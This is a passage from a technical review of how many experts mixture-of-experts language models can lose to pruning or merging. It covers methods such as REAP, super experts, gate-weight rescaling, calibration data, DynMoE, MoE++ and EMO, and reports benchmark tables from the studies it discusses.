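Here $X_i$ is the set of tokens for which the gate selects expert $i$, so the score is the average size of the expert's contribution when it runs. The method, REAP, deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. For tokens that would have gone to a deleted expert, the gate selects the next-highest-ranked expert that remains.

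How often an expert runs has no effect on its REAP score. Suppose expert A runs on 10 percent of tokens and contributes 0.2 on average when it runs, while expert B runs on 0.5 percent and contributes 3. Pruning by frequency would delete B, but REAP deletes A, even though A contributes more averaged over all tokens (0.020 against 0.015). REAP keeps B because removing it would change the few tokens that use it much more than removing A would change the tokens that use A.

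The table gives the average percentage of programming problems solved on two benchmarks, after calibration on data that included code.

| Model | Intact | Frequency, 25% removed | REAP, 25% removed | Frequency, 50% removed | REAP, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
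| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 5.6 | 62.4 |

Removing half the experts with REAP lowered the two largest models' scores by less than two points. Removing the least used half instead, known as frequency pruning, nearly destroyed both models, so a low routing share is poor evidence that an expert is irrelevant. Frequency pruning did much less damage to Qwen3-30B, and someone who tested only that model could easily have missed the problem.

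The same pruned models did worse on multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Intact | REAP, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.7 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Calibrating on general web text instead of code improved the multiple-choice results only slightly. Kimi-K2's score on tasks that require several rounds of tool use also fell, from 35.5 to 16.4 percent. Many of the deleted experts were therefore useful, though hardly for programming tests. An engineer who wants a coding assistant can do without them, but the model probably needs them to predict text of every kind, which is what it was trained to do.

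### Are the removable experts copies?

One possible explanation for cheap deletion is that the deleted experts were duplicates of others. In that case, merging should work as well as deleting. Merging replaces a group of experts with one averaged expert, which receives the group's combined gate weight. Let $r(x)$ be expert $i$'s share of the combined weight of experts $i$ and $j$, and let $\alpha$ be its fixed share in the merged expert. In a simplified analysis by Lasby and colleagues, merging the two causes a squared error of

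$$\operatorname*{average}_x\;(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\|E_i-E_j\|^2.$$

Merging two experts causes no error if they are exact duplicates, but it can if their outputs differ. Suppose one expert always outputs 4 and the other always outputs 0. The gate gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on half the inputs, and 0.1 and 0.3 on the rest, so their combined contribution is either 1.2 or 0.4. Averaging the two experts produces one that always outputs 2. With their combined weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8 on every input, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16.

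Qwen3-30B solved 36 and 40 percent of the programming problems after two merging methods halved its number of experts, compared with 54 percent after pruning with REAP. This suggests that most of the merged experts were not duplicates. The evidence is indirect because one method put tens of experts into a single group, and merging such large groups could hurt performance even if the model contained many pairs of duplicates.

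In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) searched for duplicate experts more directly. They deleted half the experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, two models with 64 routed experts per layer. For each deleted expert, they looked for a remaining expert whose output, with each component rescaled and shifted, could predict the deleted expert's output. In each model, at most three of the 832 deleted experts had a match that explained more than 40 percent of the variation in their output on new text. For a typical deleted expert, the best match explained less than 1 percent. To test the search, the researchers planted 24 rescaled copies and found all of them.

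So the removable experts in these models are not simple copies of the ones that remain. Several remaining experts together might still do a deleted expert's work, which this search could not detect, but no single one is a good substitute. Across four models, sending a deleted expert's tokens to the remaining expert with the most similar parameters was 1.2 to 6.1 points worse than sending them to the gate's next choice.

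Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, found more overlap with a different kind of measurement. They averaged each expert's output over a calibration text, which gives one vector per expert, and estimated how many independent directions these vectors cover. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the table of vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend in each direction, one estimate is

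$$d_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

Eight equally strong directions give an effective dimension of 8. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B, the effective dimension and two related estimates were at most about 65 percent of the number of experts in any layer.

The effective dimension does not show that at least a third of the experts are unnecessary, because it also falls when experts' outputs differ in size. Two experts whose average outputs are at right angles, one three times as long as the other, have an effective dimension of about 1.4, although neither can replace the other. Average outputs also don't show what an expert does with individual inputs. If $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, an expert that computes $2x$ and one that computes $-2x$ both have an average output of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. One of the related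 estimates compares experts by these two quantities, so it would treat the pair as identical even though their outputs are opposite for every input.

This work supports choosing the surviving experts jointly. REAP scores each expert separately, so it would give two strong duplicates the same high score and keep both. Wang and colleagues propose two methods, one of which builds the surviving set one expert at a time, each time adding the expert whose average output covers the most of what the set still lacks. With a quarter or half of the experts removed, their two methods achieved the best average results among those they compared.

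### One layer at a time and all layers at once

A model can also seem to need very few of its experts if a test disturbs only one layer. Engmann and colleagues tested OLMoE this way, removing experts from one of its 16 layers (numbered 0 to 15) at a time, starting with the highest gate weight. Removing seven of a token's eight active experts did little harm in the early and middle layers. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 positions in a text.

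| Active experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 nats multiplies the probability the model gives the correct token by $e^{-0.083}$, or about 0.92, and a rise of 0.431 nats multiplies it by about 0.65. Layer 9 had the largest average rise of the five layers tested from 0 to 9. The researchers tested no layer from 10 to 14, so the stronger dependence on experts may begin before the last layer.

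The averages combine many harmless removals with a few very damaging ones. In every tested layer, including the last, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at the median position. But in layer 15, the loss rose by about 2.6 nats or more at one position in 20, leaving the correct token with at most 7 percent of its former probability. In layer 9, the corresponding rise was 0.7 nats, enough to halve the probability.

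Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed because the early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts looks harmless. That may hold for small deletions, but it can't be the whole explanation for large ones. Ali and colleagues deleted half the experts in every layer of a later OLMoE release. The intact model averaged 66.8 percent accuracy on nine multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would score about 40.5 percent. Accuracy fell to 51.5 percent when they selected experts by combining how often each one runs with how much its output varies, and to 43.9 percent when they used frequency alone. The choice of experts made a large difference in nearly the same model that Engmann and colleagues studied. Even with the better rule, the model lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

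The two experiments are compatible because the single-layer test leaves much of the network intact. The other layers, and the same layer at every other position in the text, still work and can compensate for some of what is missing. The test also measures only the prediction at the altered position, so it misses any damage to later tokens, which draw on the altered representation through attention. An expert can therefore seem removable while the rest of the model compensates, even when many such experts together are indispensable.

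### Experts that the model cannot lose

In some models, a handful of experts matter more than hundreds of others. Ali and colleagues removed two particular experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 1,664 routed experts, and accuracy on the nine tasks was 8.9 points lower than after removing two random experts from the same layers. Removing 832 well-chosen experts lowered accuracy by only 6.0 points.

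In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had discovered these two experts and similar ones in other models. The table gives average scores on nine tasks for the first three models and on five harder reasoning and programming tests for DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Super experts removed | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts |
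|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

These experts occasionally produce enormous outputs. In Qwen3-30B, which has 6,144 experts, the three super experts reach values of 430 to 744, while the next-largest value is 63.5. They are in three consecutive early layers, and each adds to the same few components of the running representation. The huge values pass through nearly all the later layers, where they create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse and the later layers distribute their attention differently. So an expert can be vital because the rest of the network depends on the large values it produces on a few tokens.

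Moonlight, however, had no expert that met the criteria for a super expert. OLMoE had one candidate under a relaxed definition, but removing it changed accuracy by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

Super experts also help explain why frequency pruning can fail badly. Of the selection rules Ali and colleagues examined, only frequency deleted the more important of the two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Keeping that one expert raised the frequency-pruned model's accuracy by more than five points and closed most of the gap to the better selection rule. The collapse of Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 might have a similar cause, but Lasby and colleagues did not test this.

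Perplexity can show almost none of the damage caused by removing experts. Removing the more important expert from DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered accuracy by 5.2 points but raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76. In DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18 while the score on a set of competition math problems fell from 97.6 to 4.0 percent.

### What happens to the surviving gate weights

Deleting experts from a model requires a rule for weighting those that remain. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, show that a poor rule can do far more damage than the deletion itself. They switched off the same half of a model's experts under four rules. Two leave the deleted experts' places empty, and the other two let the gate choose replacements. The table gives the perplexity under each rule.

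| Rule for the survivors | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 9.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| No replacements, original weights | 17.2 | 799 | 11.2 |
| No replacements, weights scaled up to total one | 258,622 | 16,073 | 11.5 |
| Replacements, probabilities recalculated without the deleted experts | 45.2 | 233 | 10.9 |
| Replacements, original probabilities | 16.6 | 352 | 112 |

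The difference comes from how each model calculated its weights during training. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE use the gate's probabilities over all experts, so the weights of the few selected experts add up to less than one. If only two of a token's experts remain, with weights of 0.10 and 0.05, scaling those weights to total one makes the experts' combined output nearly seven times as large, while the running representation stays the same size. The next layer receives a mixture that did not occur in training. Qwen3-30B already scales the selected weights to total one during training, so this rule works well for it, while using the original probabilities works badly because they make its experts' output too small.

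Ali and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy. When they deleted half the experts and let the gate choose replacements, the scale that matched training was better in all four models they tested, by 1.7 to 4.7 points. Switching between two good selection rules typically changed the result by about as much. When an ablation study reports that a model needs its experts, part of the measured damage may therefore come from rescaling. Rescaling is less likely to make the damage look smaller than it is, since a badly scaled model rarely does better than a well-scaled one.

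### Which text and which test

Whether an expert looks removable also depends on the calibration data. Ali and colleagues halved the number of experts in OLMoE twice, once using general web text for calibration and once using school mathematics problems. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the intact model solved 45.5 percent, the halved version calibrated on general text solved 0.7 percent, and the halved version calibrated on mathematics solved 44.3 percent.

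The mathematics and general-text versions had 65 percent of their deleted experts in common, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Two different samples of general text led to deletions that were 94 percent the same, so the difference between the versions arose mainly because mathematics uses different experts, with little effect from sampling noise. An engineer who knows the task in advance can discard half of this model's experts, but the ones to discard depend on the task.

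Multiple-choice tests can miss a loss of this kind. In another of their tests, the researchers replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with constants, each equal to that expert's average output on general text. The models kept 92 to 97 percent of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65 percent of their original scores on the school mathematics problems, which required written solutions. OLMoE no longer solved any problem in a standard programming test. Writing a program takes hundreds of correct tokens in a row, while answering a multiple-choice question only requires giving the right option a higher probability than the others, and guessing alone earns a fair score.

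The most favourable result on general-purpose pruning comes from *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the language model gpt-oss-20b matched its original performance with about half its experts removed. With a quarter removed, it sometimes did better than the intact model. In one comparison, accuracy on MMLU rose from 56.3 to 61.7 percent after pruning calibrated on general web text. Removing experts can't have added knowledge, so the gain may come from the model giving answers in the required form more readily.

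They also found that a small calibration set was enough and that more data did not reliably help. Calibration on English text worked well for tests in seven languages as long as the pruning was moderate. Salim and colleagues suggest that load balancing causes some of the redundancy. They did not compare models trained with and without balancing, so this remains a conjecture.

Quantization also shrinks a model, but it keeps every expert and stores the parameters with fewer bits. Ali and colleagues compared models of about the same total size. Some had lost a quarter of their experts and stored the rest with 4 bits per parameter, while others kept every expert at 3 bits. On general tasks, the models that kept every expert scored 1.3 points higher for OLMoE and 1.7 for Moonlight. If a quarter of the experts had been unneeded, deleting them should have been the better choice, so these models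 seem to tolerate losing precision better than losing experts.

### Is a whole expert the right unit?

Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning programs played Atari games better with a mixture of experts, with gains that levelled off at about four experts. In *Don't Flatten, Tokenize! Unlocking the Key to SoftMoE's Efficacy in Deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) replaced the four experts with a single one four times as wide, which performed about as well over 20 games, with five runs for each. Most of the benefit came from dividing the image representation into tokens instead of flattening it into one long list of numbers.

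Sokar and colleagues describe most of the experts as redundant, but the experiment shows only that dividing the network into separate experts was unnecessary, because the wide expert had roughly as much capacity as the four it replaced. The network had little opportunity to learn to ignore any of them, since in this type of mixture every expert receives weighted averages of all the tokens. The researchers also tried to make better use of the experts by periodically resetting some of their parameters, which raised the scores of one learning program and lowered those of another.

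In language models, the same expert may contain both useful and useless parts. An expert contains many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the input and adds a fixed direction to the output. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks neurons by the size of their contribution, including the gate weight, to text from a given domain. Across six models, the top 6 percent of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between two samples of the same domain, but by only 15 to 24 percent between different domains. Many experts contained important neurons for several domains, so deleting a whole expert can damage more than one skill.

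The study therefore pruned neurons across all the experts and kept a different number in each. With a quarter of the neurons removed, the six models retained 91 to 98 percent of their original performance on average. For GLM-4.7-Flash, this method scored 2.9 points higher over 11 tasks than deleting a quarter of the experts with REAP. This modest advantage comes from one model, but it suggests that experts worth keeping can contain unneeded neurons, which a count of removable experts leaves out.

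## Can training be designed to shed surplus experts?

An engineer who deletes experts from a finished model must decide how many to remove, and the damage depends on how the model happened to divide its work. Training can be designed to handle part of this problem, either by changing the number of experts as it runs or by arranging them so that a user can later leave most of them out.

### Adding and deleting experts during training

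Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Mixture of Experts*, let training choose the number of experts. Their method, DynMoE, gives each expert $i$ a direction $w_i$ and a threshold $G_i$, both trainable. The expert runs on a token with representation $x$ whenever

$$\cos(x,w_i)>G_i,$$

and the layer's output is the plain average of all the experts that run. Unlike softmax weights, these tests are independent of one another, so a token can activate every expert or none.

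DynMoE periodically checks which experts recent tokens activated, often every 100 to 300 training steps. It deletes any expert that no token activated. If some tokens activated no expert, it adds one with a threshold of zero and a direction equal to the sum of those tokens' representations, scaled to length 1. The new expert therefore runs on every token whose representation is less than 90 degrees from that sum, including tokens that already had an expert.

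Both rules depend on whether experts are used rather than whether they are needed. An expert that receives even one token is kept, so two duplicates both survive as long as each keeps receiving tokens. A single token without an expert also triggers an addition, whether or not a new expert would lower the loss. The number of experts could easily grow too large, so Guo and colleagues set a maximum, which was four per layer in their models for answering questions about images. One of these models started with two experts per layer and ended with all four in use in its first layer, so the maximum may have determined the number there.

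On five language-understanding tasks, DynMoE averaged 81.6 points, while mixtures with a fixed 8 or 16 experts averaged between 81.3 and 81.8. The mixtures with 16 experts did no better overall than those with 8, so at least half of the 16 were surplus for these tasks. DynMoE's accuracy alone can't show whether it found and deleted surplus experts.

In the image-question model, DynMoE did reduce computation, running an average of 1.25 experts per token instead of two. In the upper layers, most tokens went to the same expert. Memory use was 5.98 gigabytes, the same as for the ordinary mixture, because the implementation kept unused experts loaded. Adding a load-balancing penalty raised the number of experts per token in the first layer from 2.1 to 2.9 and slightly lowered performance.

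### Putting a prior on the number of experts

A Bayesian method can treat the number of experts as unknown. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves that if the prior gives every possible number some probability, the posterior converges to the true number as the data grow without limit. The $d/2$ rule, by contrast, applies when the researcher fixes too large a number in advance.

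The posterior can find the number of experts here. Suppose three experts generated the data. A five-expert model can match them exactly only if its extra experts have zero weight or duplicate others, and a continuous prior gives such parameter values zero probability. A three-expert model can match them without this restriction, so the posterior comes to favour it.

The theorem holds for almost all true parameter values, meaning the prior gives the set of exceptions zero probability. It also assumes that a mixture of this kind generated the data. Text from the web has no true number of experts, and gradient descent does not compute a posterior, so the result offers little direct help in training a language model.

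*Horseshoe Mixtures-of-Experts (HS-MoE)* (2026) instead uses a horseshoe prior to make the gate sparse. This prior puts much of its probability very close to zero but allows large values, so it shrinks weak coefficients strongly and strong ones hardly at all. However, a sparse gate doesn't necessarily mean fewer experts. In an ordinary softmax gate, an expert whose coefficients are all zero scores zero on every input, but it still gets considerable weight wherever the other scores are also near zero.

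### Giving the gate a cheap way to decline

A top-k gate has to run $k$ experts on every token, even on a comma that may need only one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MoE++*, added experts that do almost no computation. A zero expert outputs nothing, and a copy expert returns the token's representation $x$ unchanged. A constant expert returns

$$\alpha_1x+\alpha_2v,$$

where $v$ is a trainable vector and a small softmax sets the proportions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for each token. If a top-2 gate picks one ordinary expert and the zero expert, the layer computes only one real network for that token.

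The standard balancing penalty would push the gate to use every expert equally, cheap or not. Jin, Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty on the cheap experts by a constant $\tau$. At balance, an ordinary expert receives $\tau$ times as many tokens as a cheap one. With $N$ ordinary and $Z$ cheap experts, the fraction of selections that go to ordinary experts is

$$\frac{\tau N}{\tau N+Z}.$$

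With 16 ordinary and four low-compute experts, ordinary experts get 80 percent of selections if $\tau=1$ and 67 percent if $\tau=0.5$, or 1.6 and 1.3 ordinary experts per token. The designer thus largely decides in advance how much computation the model skips, and the gate learns which tokens to skip it for.

A model of this kind with seven billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, did better than a larger ordinary mixture, OpenMoE-8B/32E, while using about 57 percent as much computation. Expert layers in this design processed tokens 15 to 111 percent faster than those in ordinary mixtures of the same size. The low-computation experts may not fully explain the accuracy, because the design also passes each layer's gate scores to the next layer's gate.

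*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* describes the same idea in a much larger model. The average number of ordinary experts per token stayed close to eight, but the standard deviation grew to three as the gate learned to use many more for some tokens than for others. With the same computation, a model with zero-computation experts reached a lower validation loss than one without them.

Skipping an expert on one token is different from removing it permanently. A comma may bypass every ordinary expert while the next word uses two, so all the experts have to stay in memory. Load balancing also keeps sending tokens to any surplus experts. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) lists several related methods, such as empty "null" experts and gates that learn a different $k$ for each token. It describes only DynMoE as also adjusting the total number of experts.

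### Training small groups of experts to work alone

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO so that a user interested in one subject could load a small part of the model. They kept all 128 experts per layer but changed how the gate chooses among the 127 routed ones during training.

For each document, the gate calculates its usual softmax weights for every token and averages them over the document. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool. The gate then routes each token only to experts in this pool, using weights rescaled to add up to one across the pool.

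Suppose four experts have average weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 across a document, and the pool holds the top two. A token with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 would normally go to the third expert. The pool excludes that expert, so the token goes to the second, with a rescaled weight of 0.75. Since most documents stay on one subject, experts that share a pool learn to handle that subject together, without anyone labelling the documents.

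For each document, training randomly draws a pool size $d$ between eight and all 127 routed experts. In a shorter trial with the pool fixed at 32, the model answered 36.6 percent of MMLU questions correctly with 32 experts but only 33.6 percent with all of them, because it had adapted to one pool size. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0 percent with 32 experts and 38.1 percent with all of them.

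Balancing also has to cover many documents at once, because balancing over only a few works against the pools and made training unstable.

After training, the user runs a few examples from the chosen subject through the model, ranks the experts in each layer by average gate weight, keeps the highest-ranked and deletes the rest. Even a single example, with worked demonstrations in the prompt, was enough to choose a good group. Keeping 25 percent of the experts lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and keeping 12.5 percent lowered it by about three. The same cuts lowered the accuracy of an ordinary mixture trained on the same data by about 10 and 15 points. A more elaborate selection method helped the ordinary model when many experts remained, but it didn't prevent the steep drop in accuracy when few did.

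Wang and colleagues also tried adding the pools late. They trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on one trillion tokens and imposed the pools only for a final 50 billion. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly without further training.

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout training | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
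| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late version lost 3.5 points with 32 experts, far less than the ordinary model. A mixture can therefore reorganise much of its work after most of its training is done, though not as well as one that had pools from the start.

The pools lower most scores when all the experts are available. The full EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary mixture on four of the five sets of tests and 0.4 points above it on the other, though Wang and colleagues describe it as matching the ordinary mixture. Small groups of experts also did poorly on MMLU's miscellaneous questions, where small models trained from scratch beat them.

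On specific subjects, by contrast, a group of 32 experts did as well as or better than a 32-expert model trained from scratch on the same 130 billion tokens. The other 96 experts per layer therefore appear to be surplus for any one of those subjects, but not for the model as a whole, which uses them for other subjects. EMO concentrates each subject's skills in a few experts, while global balancing keeps every expert in use for at least some subjects.

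### Deleting experts while fine-tuning on one task

In *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to shed experts while fine-tuning a pretrained model for a narrow task. Their small language model had 32 experts in each of two layers. They divided fine-tuning into 32 periods and, at the end of each, deleted the experts whose total gate weight for that period was below a chosen fraction of an equal share. Halfway through fine-tuning, they deleted all but the leading expert in each layer, then continued fine-tuning with one expert per layer.

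| Model | Average score on language tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network without extra experts | 85.32 |
| Mixture with all 32 experts | 86.80 |
| One expert left after half of fine-tuning | 86.16 |
| One expert left only near the end | 84.63 |

Chen and colleagues report that the single expert preserved 99.3 percent of the mixture's benefits, but that figure is the ratio of their scores, 86.16 to 86.80. The mixture scored 1.48 points higher than the ordinary network, and the single expert kept 0.84 points of that advantage, or 57 percent. When the researchers deleted experts one by one until the end of training, the last remaining expert did worse than the ordinary network, probably because it had too little time to adapt to working alone.

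Gate weight was Chen and colleagues' guide to which experts mattered, but they had no proof that it would find the right ones. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, proved that another measure works in a simplified setting. Each expert has a gate vector $w_i$, and the measure is how much fine-tuning lengthens it:

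$$\Delta_i=\|w_i^{\text{after}}\|-\|w_i^{\text{before}}\|.$$

In this setting, every input is a set of tokens, exactly one of which determines a yes-or-no label. Each expert picks the $l$ tokens that its gate vector scores highest. If an expert already picks the decisive token fairly often before fine-tuning, it learns to pick it every time, and its gate vector lengthens by more than $1.5\log l$, or about 2.4 for $l=5$. If an expert almost never picks the decisive token, it continues to miss it. The irrelevant tokens are equally common under both labels, so their effects on that expert's gate vector largely cancel, and the change in the vector shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows.

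Deleting the experts whose gate vectors lengthened least during fine-tuning keeps accuracy perfect, as long as the fraction deleted is no larger than the fraction that had not learned the decisive pattern. The proof also covers deleting all but a small number of experts, provided the network is fine-tuned again afterward. Fine-tuning reveals which experts are useless, but they continue to process irrelevant tokens until someone deletes them, so the network does not prune itself.

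The proof assumes two classes, fixed output weights and very tidy data, and the measure does not detect a gate vector that turns without changing length. Even so, the measure worked well on real image classifiers with eight experts in each of six layers. While staying within about one point of the original accuracy, Chowdhury and colleagues could delete 75 percent of the experts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but fewer for more demanding tasks, with 50 percent for CIFAR-100 and 42 percent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure required retraining after deletion, and it was the highest possible because every token had to go to two of the eight experts.

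### When a smaller model is the better choice

A designer who knows that only a few experts will fit in memory could train a small mixture from the start. Sarkar, Lausen and colleagues at Amazon compared this option with training a large mixture and shrinking it in *Revisiting SMoE Language Models by Evaluating Inefficiencies with Task Specific Expert Pruning* (2024). They trained language models with 8, 32, 64 and 128 experts per expert layer, one active per token, on 40 billion tokens each. Then they pruned experts from the larger models and fine-tuned every model on the same tasks.

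One shrinking method kept the experts that ran most often on the task. The other grouped experts with similar gate scores, matched up their corresponding neurons, and averaged their parameters to merge each group into a single expert. The table shows the average difference across six language tasks between the shrunken model and a model trained with the smaller number of experts from the start.

| Experts per layer | Deleting the least used | Merging similar experts |
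|---|---|---|
| 32 reduced to 8 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| 64 reduced to 32 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 64 reduced to 8 | – | −0.2 |
| 128 reduced to 64 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| 128 reduced to 32 | – | −0.9 |
| 128 reduced to 8 | – | −1.8 |

Deleting the least used experts gave worse results than the smaller model on every task in all three comparisons. When experts were merged instead, the 32-expert model could shrink by a factor of four and still outperform the smaller model, while the 64- and 128-expert models could shrink only by a factor of two. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the limit depends on the original number of experts. The exact limit is uncertain because differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily be due to chance, but at stronger reductions the 128-expert model falls behind by larger and more consistent margins.

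The intact 128-expert model scored 3.0 points higher on average than the eight-expert model, so the additional experts had learned something useful for these tasks. Neither method could fit much of what they had learned into eight experts. When memory is limited at deployment, it may therefore be better to train a model with fewer experts from the start, unless training prepares small groups of experts to work alone, as EMO's does.

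### Translation with a quarter of the experts

Much heavier pruning can work in current models if the task is narrow enough. The model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and runs four per token. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) reduced it to a translation model in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*. They ranked experts by average gate weight on translation examples, and kept more experts in layers where routing differed most between English and other languages, mainly the first and last layers.

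The table shows automatic translation quality scores on a scale of 0 to 1, averaged over translation into and out of English for five languages. Retraining used 10,000 translations generated by the original model.

| Experts deleted | Retraining | Translation score | Stored size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.942 | 39.0 |
| 50% | No | 0.930 | 21.2 |
| 69% | No | 0.859 | – |
| 69% | Yes | 0.904 | – |
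| 75% | Yes | 0.902 | 12.3 |
| 87.5% | Yes | 0.871 | 7.8 |

Without retraining, heavily pruned models often gave malformed answers or reasoned in endless loops, although the translations they completed could still be good. After the heaviest pruning, every answer failed until the researchers retrained the model. Retraining seems mainly to have restored the models' ability to carry out the task in an orderly way.

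Choosing experts using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic also preserved translation for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, so the surviving experts do more than store particular language pairs. Ranking by gate weight worked better here than REAP, which scores experts with large outputs higher. With Qwen3-30B, REAP did better at high pruning rates, but by then every method had already damaged the model considerably.

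Pruning saves only memory, because the pruned model still runs four experts per token. With 87.5 percent of experts pruned, only four remain in each layer, so every token uses the same four. Recovery was weaker for Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, and Martin and colleagues tested only translation.

TranslateGemma-4B, a 4.3-billion-parameter model trained specifically for translation, scored 0.945, slightly higher than the intact gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters. The pruned model closest in size to TranslateGemma-4B, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 0.871. The two models had different training data, so this is not a controlled test. But it suggests that most of gpt-oss-20b's experts are surplus for translation, and that deleting them produces a worse translator than training a small model for the task.
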